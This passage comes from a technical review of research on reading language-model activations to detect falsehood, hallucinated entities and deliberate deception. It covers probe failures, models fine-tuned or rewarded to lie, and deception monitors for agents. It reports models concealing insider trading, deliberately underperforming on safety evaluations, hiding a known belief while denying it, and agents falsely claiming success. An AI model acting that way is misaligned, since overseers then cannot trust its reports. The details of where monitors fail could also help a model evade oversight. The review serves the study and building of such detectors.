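Here θ is the "truthful" direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain on LLaMA-7B was smaller, from 30.5% to 43.5% in a test with little training data. Putting example answers in the prompt scored higher, at 49.5%.

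The choice of θ made a large difference. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, where the score again started at 30.5%, the direction from the average false answer to the average true one raised it to 42.3%. The probe's weights raised it only to 34.8%, and a random direction to 31.2%. A direction can therefore separate true answers from false ones quite well but have little effect on what the model writes.

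### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies at the fourth-last layer:

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements, new topic | 82% | 77% |
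| Negated statements, new topic | 37% | 46% |
| Negated statements, after adding the originals and negations from the other topic to training | 57% | 63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify about 18% of the negated facts correctly, because it would be wrong on the negation of every fact it had classified correctly. The probe's actual accuracy of 37% suggests that negation changed its scores, but by much too little.

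CCS also failed in their reconstruction, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%, even though its loss was very low. At two of the three layers, the probe gave nearly every plain statement a score close to 1 and nearly every negated one a score close to 0, which makes the loss almost zero whether or not the statements are true. Subtracting each group's average would largely prevent this in a purely linear probe, because both groups would then have the same average raw score. But the reported probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, which gave it other ways to detect the negation. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann found accuracy close to chance across the various methods and settings they tried.

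### Truth and properties that resemble it

More negated examples in the training data might fix the first problem. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer. To train a probe, researchers need statements that the model could plausibly know about and that people can label without dispute. This rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements that remain, truth coincides almost perfectly with other properties:

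- The statement is true and commonly believed.
- It is true and easy to verify online.
- It is true and written in the style of Wikipedia.

A probe that detects a property that coincides with truth in the test data, such as being commonly believed, would do just as well there as a probe for truth. A probe for common belief might even do better if some labels reflect that belief. Researchers can rule out one or two of these alternatives with better data, but not all of them, because they need statements whose truth they can establish. A probe would be most useful for statements that nobody can label as true or false.

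CCS needs no labels, but logical consistency doesn't single out truth either. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few features inside a model to be consistent in this way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how CCS, after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No", relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, though it may be something else.

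A probe could predict truth perfectly without revealing what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts are based only on his uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann propose that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first of these conditions.

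They regard whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question, because keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text.

### Statements and their opposites

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) agreed that the earlier probes failed on negation and suggested a reason. A model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. A plain statement that links closely associated things is usually true, and its negation is usually false. A probe trained only on plain statements can therefore learn to detect association instead of truth, but a probe trained on both kinds can't rely on association.

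To test this, they built sets of very simple statements. The last column shows how strongly the statements' truth correlated with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them.

| Set | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Tokyo is not in Japan. | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "carne" means "meat". | 0.95 |
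| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |

Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other sets. When the training statements were about cities, most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words. Larger models also gave better results. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and their opposites, were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words, which shared wording can hardly explain.

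Plausibility can't fully explain the truth probes' accuracy either. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on datasets where the true statements tended to be less likely.

They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They shifted the activations of false Spanish statements along it and measured how far the model moved from labelling them "FALSE" to labelling them "TRUE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction from cities and negated cities had an effect of 0.85, and 0.97 when they shifted true statements towards "FALSE". The logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified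 the statements about as accurately.

This is some of the best evidence on whether models use the directions that probes find, but a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no facts involved, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. True statements in the Spanish set are nearly always the likely ones, so pushing the model towards plausibility could produce much the same result. Repeating the experiment on negated statements about Spanish words would better separate the effect of truth from that of plausibility.

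So the negation failures seem to come from flaws in the early training data, at least for larger models. The conceptual objection mostly still applies. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they chose only uncontroversial statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose a probe with more than two classes, which could at least accommodate statements like the one about France.

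### Which token to read

Results on prepared statements may not apply to the answers a model writes, which are the ones users need to assess. The direction that Lee and colleagues learned from ready-made answers did no better than guessing on generated answers.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a probe predicts whether an answer is correct depends heavily on which token it reads. The paper defines "exact answer tokens" as those that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed, such as "Hartford", but not "iconic", in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Another language model picked out these tokens, and the probe read the last of them. The table gives AUROC for two models on trivia questions, on Winobias (which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to)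 and on mathematics.

| Method | Mistral 7B: trivia, Winobias, maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia, Winobias, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75, 0.53, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.61, 0.89 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76, 0.82, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.72 |
| Probe on the last generated token | 0.71, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.86, 0.82 |
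| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.95 |

Probes that read the exact answer token did best in every case, though for Llama on trivia they beat probes on the last token by only 0.02. A fair comparison should also include the computation needed to find the exact answer token, which takes a second model.

The probe at the end of the question reads the activations before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to answer incorrectly. It still scores 0.80 or more on Winobias. If a model tends to fail when a sentence contradicts a stereotype, a probe can predict its errors by detecting such sentences, without any information about whether a particular answer is true. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore also applies to probes on generated answers.

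The transfer results also fit that interpretation. Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked on new tasks only if these required similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes were no better than the model's logits, and sometimes worse. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. The probes may instead have learned a different sign of difficulty for each task. Either way, a probe needs to be validated again before it is used on a new kind of question.

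### Invented names in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so judging the whole text as true or false is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues use probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model writes it.

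In one study, models wrote long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. A linear probe scored every token, and each entity's score was the highest among its tokens.

Training is complicated because usually only part of an incorrect entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie in the final "02", but an ordinary token-by-token loss would also penalise low scores on the other tokens. Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem with harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly. Obeso and colleagues start with the token-by-token loss, which gives the probe more to learn from, and gradually move to a loss on the entity's highest score alone.

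On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.87. Also training small additions to the model's weights raised it to 0.90, but this slightly alters the model being monitored. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, and did better on long ones than probes trained on short answers. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, which is hard to reconcile with Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is specific to a skill. Broader training data may explain the difference.

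The labels are the weakest part of the study. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of them. In a second check, with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the correct entities. If one entity in five were false, then out of 1,000 entities Claude would flag about 161 false ones and about 126 correct ones.

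Obeso and colleagues also count an entity as hallucinated when Claude found too little information to decide. A real but obscure court case can therefore get the same label as an invented one. The probe may partly learn to detect whether an entity is hard to verify online, one of the properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. This can still be a helpful warning for some users, since an obscure citation is worth checking anyway.

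They also report that a probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations in text from another. The probe must then rely on how the model reading the text represents it, not on the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. That representation could reflect knowledge of the facts or patterns typical of invented details.

### Confidence and repeated sampling

The main alternatives to a probe need no labelled training data. The simplest methods either use the probabilities of the words in the answer or show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, both always did worse than a probe on the activations at the exact answer, by margins that varied widely. On trivia with Llama 3, the lowest logit scored 0.79 and the probe 0.83. The gap was wider on Winobias, where they scored 0.61 and 0.93, perhaps because a model that follows a stereotype can be confident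 and wrong.

Sampling methods ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

The score is 0 if all ten answers agree, and a high score suggests that the model is guessing. But a model that repeats the same misconception ten times also gets 0, so the method can't catch consistent errors. A probe could in principle catch them if its training data contain such errors.

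On the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, a version of semantic entropy scored 0.71, against 0.87 for the linear probe. Semantic entropy also multiplies the compute needed for each answer, because it requires sampling several. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer's activations avoids most of this extra compute. Obeso and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive but lower than that of actual sampling.

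These comparisons favour the probes because they were trained on labelled examples of the same kind as the test, while the other methods used none. On an unfamiliar task the advantage can disappear, as Orgad and colleagues' transfer results show. Training a probe is probably the better choice for someone who has a few thousand checked answers from the intended use. Without those answers, confidence scores are a safer starting point, and sampling is worth the extra computation when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Sampling also works on models whose activations the user cannot access.

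### Models trained to give wrong answers

All these methods deal mainly with errors. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, asks whether training a model to answer falsely leaves a trace in its activations. She fine-tuned two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. She trained both with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

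A linear probe separated the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. On exam questions from a different collection, it still scored above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the smallest.

In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe also separated those with scores of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning of any kind leaves detectable traces, so a probe could get such scores just by recognising which adapter is in use.

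She argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the average cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.05, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But this shows only that the direction separating the honest and dishonest adapters is different from the one separating the two random adapters. Each pair of adapters could have its own fingerprint, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

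Rewording the questions cut the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on how the questions are phrased, though it is odd that it still worked on exam questions but failed on paraphrases. She notes that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If the direction came from the earlier adapters, it may have failed because it was specific to them. An attempt to steer the models along the direction was inconclusive, because steering strong enough to have an effect often produced repetitive nonsense.

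The study therefore gives no good evidence that the probe detects dishonesty, because the probe could have produced the main result just by recognising the fine-tuning. The same procedure scored between 0.73 and 0.84 on the original models, before any fine-tuning. These scores are more informative, and they are similar to those of other probes for true and false answers.

Zolfaghari calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and doesn't claim that the models still represent the correct answers. A model trained on wrong answers may simply have learned them. A test for dishonesty would need a single model that answers both truthfully and falsely, with separate evidence that it represents the truth in both cases. Even then, a truth probe would probably not flag a statement that is true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found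 that some models could reliably deceive in this way.

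## Probes for deliberate deception

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have made a mistake, or it may represent Canberra as the capital and name Sydney anyway. A truth probe can flag the answer in either case because it is false, but a deception probe should flag it only in the second case.

### Errors, lies and deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) aims to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This stricter standard excludes errors, hallucinations, and knowing falsehoods told without intent to mislead.

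Nobody can look up what a model believes, so researchers need a working test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong something it otherwise gets right. That removes most plain errors, but Smith and colleagues describe several ways in which such labels can still mislead:

- The false answer may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
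- The model may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt asked it to, with no intent of its own to mislead.
- The prompt may change what the model represents as true, which would make its false answer sincere.

Errors in the answer key can also produce wrong labels. Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of honest and lying replies, includes questions about hazardous science that a model might answer wrongly to avoid causing harm. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the key. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but where the key is wrong, an honest and correct reply may be labeled a lie.

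### Paired instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood. They trained their probes on paired conversations. In one, they told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. Both conversations continue with the same true fact, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, which the researchers wrote into the conversation instead of having the model generate it.

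Since the two replies are identical, a probe can't tell them apart by their content. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens of each reply. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains that this keeps the probe from learning whether the fact is true, because a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the..." could still turn out true or false. The only remaining difference is how the instruction changes the model's processing of the same words.

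The probe is a logistic regression on activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. It scores every token of a new reply and averages the scores. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe falsely flags 1% of ordinary chat replies from Alpaca.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more complex situations, in which the model played a character with a reason to deceive someone, concealed insider trading, or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. Because the probe transferred so well from simple factual statements to these situations, the method became the standard starting point for later work. However, they warned that the probe's score partly reflects whether a scenario involves deception, not only whether the reply is deceptive.

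### Three detection rates for one probe

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe on the same model and layer in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. On the role-play test, their probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive replies at the 1% threshold. They say this matches the original.

Cooney and colleagues also rebuilt it, and found that the published code didn't do what the paper described. The paper averages the token scores within each reply, then sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code pooled the tokens of all the replies and took the score that 1% of single tokens exceed. After they corrected this, the detection rate on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%. (The direction is a little surprising. Single tokens usually vary more than averages, so the pooled threshold ought to be the stricter one. Perhaps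 some short replies have very high averages but add few tokens to the pool.)

A detection rate means little without its exact threshold rule, since 96%, 86.7% and 73.2% all describe essentially the same probe on the same test. The AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

### Models that withhold censored facts

Casademunt and colleagues then tested the method on two Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developers trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often make false claims about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly. They are a more natural test than most because their developers didn't build them for an experiment on lying.

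There is good evidence that the models have learned the facts. Over ten attempts at each of 90 questions, the smaller model mentioned 26% of the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it mentioned 73%. The examples included nothing about the censored subjects, so they can't have taught it those facts. The strict definition of a lie requires that the model represent the truth at the moment it writes a particular falsehood, which is harder to show.

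The Qwen3 probes used the best of ten instruction pairs and the best layer. The table compares them with two judges that read the text. In the second row, each Qwen3 model judges its own answers, presented as if another model had written them.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged, true answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged, true answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.7%, 43.0% | 68.7%, 3.2% |
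| The same model as judge | 80.9%, 8.3% | 95.5%, 29.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8%, 6.1% | 99.1%, 6.5% |

A threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat flagged 43% of the larger model's truthful answers. The probe may be responding partly to the subject, since even a true answer about Tiananmen Square is unlike ordinary chat. The smaller model's rate was much lower, at 3.2%, but this may represent a single answer, because the false-alarm rates in that column suggest a total of only about 31 truthful answers.

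Asking the model worked clearly better than probing it for Qwen3-32B and about equally well for the smaller model, though probing takes less compute. The probes also did worse on the original role-play test than the probe on Llama, with AUROCs of 0.791 and 0.817 compared with 0.963.

### Probes aimed at particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the 2025 recipe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B and found a mean AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset of simple lies that the model is prompted to tell, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. It was 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to lie about facts it knows.

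On MASK, the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flags the truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score a truthful reply this way when the role calls for a lie.

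Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and rules for choosing tokens to find out which choice most affects their performance. The wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They therefore wrote 16 instruction pairs, each for one kind of deception, such as evasion, bluffing, concealment or forgery. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. A single probe chosen in advance for its average performance reached only 0.721.

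Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pairs only after seeing the results, so they ran two checks. They split each dataset in half, and the best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the top three probes for only 8. Aiming a probe at a known threat seems to help, though the kinds overlap a lot and an operator has to know which kind of deception to expect.

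Probes trained directly on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain information that separates the honest replies from the deceptive ones, though the difference is sometimes superficial. Probes trained on the paired instructions often fail to detect it.

Model size may be part of the reason. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar probes scored at most 0.706 on role-play, and suggests that the 2025 probe did better because truth has a clearer linear structure in larger models. But the same probes scored up to 0.992 on another test in which, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the system prompt differs. The probes transferred well when the system prompt showed whether the reply was deceptive, and badly when they had to rely on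 the reply itself.

### Lies with a verified belief behind them

Cooney and colleagues wanted test cases in which the model demonstrably represents the truth while denying it. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One version treats the user as female and uses feminine endings when translating a sentence into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no such information. The researchers kept only lies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

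The 2025 recipe detected lies requested by a prompt well, with a median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest replies) of 0.84 across 31 models. It tended to work better on more capable models. On the trained models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold.

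The probe apparently fails on this style of lie whether the lie comes from fine-tuning or from a prompt. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt, balanced accuracy was still 0.50 and AUROC was 0.68. A language model that read the fine-tuned models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the lies.

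### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Training a model against a probe can weaken the probe, but low scores also occur without such training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) proposes that scores below 0.5 result from the data used to train the probe, which is a simpler explanation than the model having hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The argument uses a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

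| Speaker | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Training a probe for truth only on examples with allies, where the model is honest, leaves it unclear whether the probe detects truth or the answer the model is about to give. Both properties give the same labels for the same activations, so training a probe for either one produces the same probe. Testing it on more allies doesn't help, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

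In rival cases, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth, for example, scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer, because it ranks the cases backwards for truth. A truth score near 0 is therefore evidence that the probe has picked up something closely related to the truth, whereas a score near 0.5 is not.

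The character that the model is about to write could also coincide with both. Jayabahu separates it from them by giving each prompt a new random code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that the letter alone carries no information about the value.

Training the probe on allies and rivals together, labelled by the true value, fixes this problem. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely and almost every ally truthfully. At the last layer, probes trained on allies alone averaged 0.006 on rivals over three training runs, while probes trained on both scored 1.000 in all three. In four other reward-trained models, probes trained on allies alone scored between 0.000 and 0.056, and probes trained on both scored 1.000.

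An ally-trained probe doesn't always track the model's answer instead of the truth. In two models that gave rivals the same value whatever the secret was, these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 at detecting the true value. In the models where this score collapsed, probes at earlier layers often still scored 1.000. This would make sense if a model first retrieves the true value and only later prepares what to say.

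Another experiment shows that a probe can score well on honest cases and still do badly on deceptive ones. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 rewordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one of them, he compared a probe retrained on that wording with a probe trained once on a reference wording. Both scored perfectly on the cases involving allies, but on the same rival cases, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

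The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. A score of 1.000 also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu shifted the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

The secret also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the secret value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe was at chance until layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in that version.

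### Hypotheses that failed

Jayabahu also tried to predict when an ally-trained probe would go wrong, without much success.

Eight comparisons found no evidence that models rewarded for deceiving hide the truth more than models instructed to deceive. In each, both versions were always truthful to allies and always false to rivals, and both scored 0.000. The scores did differ on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under instruction, but the instructed version lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time.

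The rate of deception didn't predict the probes' scores either. An instructed Mistral model lied to every rival, and its probe scored 0.970. That model was also truthful to only 53% of allies, so it wasn't playing the game properly. An instructed Gemma model lied to about 80% of rivals, but its probe scored 0.015.

The probes' scores did not track how confident the answers were, which was the remaining possible explanation for the flip. As Jayabahu strengthened the instruction in five steps, Llama's answers to rivals became steadily more certain, but the retrained probes scored 1.000, 0.790, 0.998, 1.000 and 0.080. Aliasing explains why a probe can go either way, but not which way a given probe will go.

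### Truthful answers that break the instructions

Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures in other studies. The 2025 probe also had different training data, with both honest and dishonest instructions. Its labels record which instruction the model received, and the open question is how often this matches whether the model is lying. If a model lies in a share h of cases under the honest instruction and a share d under the dishonest one, and both are equally common, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

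½ × [(1 − h) + d]

For a model that always obeys, h is 0 and d is 1, so the labels never differ. For Llama-3.1-8B in the game, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, so the labels agreed in about 78% of cases. The facts inserted in the 2025 training data are all true, so a probe has no lies to learn from. Jayabahu imitated this setup with inserted replies that never stated the secret. None of these replies was a lie, but a probe could still tell the two instructions apart, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new cases and wordings.

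*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in 2025, so its size can't explain the failures. Models answered factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who holds that the Sun circles the Earth. In the easy version, the true answers come from the normal assistant and the false ones from the character, so the system prompt alone reveals which is which. In the harder version, both true and false answers appear under the character's prompt.

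A separate test checks whether the probe distinguishes truthfulness from following instructions. When the instruction is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe must rank the correct answer in round brackets as more truthful than a wrong answer in square brackets.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
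| Paired instructions (2025) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (2025) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe is trained on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the researchers insert both the right and the wrong answer and label each by its truth. True answers that disobey the prompt serve the same purpose as the rivals in Jayabahu's game. The score of 1.000 is unsurprising, since the training data was built to separate truth from obedience. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters.

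Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers appeared under the character's prompt.

Whether the new probe detects deception is also debatable. A model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count its claims as lies because they contradict what the default assistant says, and because users see the same false content whatever the model intends. They also removed every question that the default assistant gets wrong, so the test contains no honest mistakes and can't show whether the probe would flag them.

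## Probes on AI agents at work

In most of the deception tests so far, the probe assessed a single reply. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, calling tools and reading their results, before it reports back to the user. Each step is another chance for a detector to catch misbehaviour or raise a false alarm, and most runs contain no misbehaviour.

### Replaying transcripts through another model

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. Each task included a source of pressure, for example a failing tool or a notice from a supposed authority. Gemini 3.8 Flash then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done.

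The judge looked for false claims (falsification), omissions of important known facts (concealment) and evasive wording (equivocation). An agent that fails and reports its failure doesn't count as deceptive. The labels describe the report regardless of intent, so a careless false claim of success can count as falsification.

Outsiders have no access to Gemini's activations. Zhang and colleagues therefore fed finished transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained a logistic regression for each type of deception on its activations at layer 27. A run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote. These are the results on Gemini's transcripts:

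| Detector | Deceptive runs, other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37, 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39, 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The combined detector raises an alarm when any of the three probes does. Its test includes only two more deceptive runs than the falsification probe's, so it provides almost no evidence about detecting concealment or equivocation. At the 2% threshold, the combined detector catches 14 runs, compared with 21 for the falsification probe. The extra probes probably accounted for some of the allowed false alarms while detecting few deceptive runs.

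Like the hallucination probes that Obeso and colleagues used on another model's text, this probe relies on how the reading model represents the words. It can detect a mismatch between a tool's error message and a later claim of success, because both are in the text, but it can't detect anything that Gemini represented and never wrote down. Detecting such things is a large part of the reason for reading activations. This probe is closer to a text monitor that outputs a classifier's result instead of a written verdict. It also saves much less compute than probes usually do, because GLM has to process the whole transcript. Its advantage is that it works on models whose activations are unavailable.

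Zhang and colleagues don't compare the probe with asking GLM to judge the transcript, so it is unclear whether the activations add anything. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote synthetic dialogues for the training data, because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce. Its biases may therefore have affected both the training examples and the test labels.

### Why a high AUROC can go with few catches

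AUROC reflects all the honest runs, but a strict threshold depends only on the few with the highest scores. Suppose 6 of the 295 honest runs score above every deceptive run, and every deceptive run scores above the other 289. The AUROC is 289/295, or 0.98. A threshold that flags three honest runs, about 1%, catches no deceptive runs. Lowering it to just below the lowest-scoring deceptive run catches all 37, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The jump from 18.9% to 100% in the table suggests a similar cluster of honest text with high scores.

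The false-alarm rates in the table are also per turn, while the catch rates are per run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the conversion for a run of n turns, each with an independent false-alarm rate p:

share of honest runs flagged = 1 − (1 − p)^n

AgentDecept's runs average 16 turns, so a 2% false-alarm rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs if false alarms were independent across turns. They can't be independent if the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs from the same set. If 28% of honest runs scored above the 43% of deceptive runs that the probe misses, the AUROC could be at most 0.88. That AUROC of 0.979 would allow at most about 5% of honest runs above the threshold, so the false alarms would have to be concentrated in a few runs.

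When deception is rare, even a 5% false positive rate can mean that most flagged runs are honest. The judge found deception in 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, all of it falsification. If the probe worked as well on Astra's transcripts as on Gemini's, in 1,000 runs it would catch about 10 of the 17 deceptive ones and flag up to 49 honest ones. At that upper limit, about one flagged run in six would be deceptive. If turns were independent, the figure would be about one in 28.

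Gao found a larger gap with probes that predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. One probe averaged the agent's activations before its next action and had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. Each test case contained ten attempts, and Gao set the threshold so that safe attempts would trigger alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A probe on the last token detected two. Its threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate flagged safe attempts in 18.7% of cases on new tasks.

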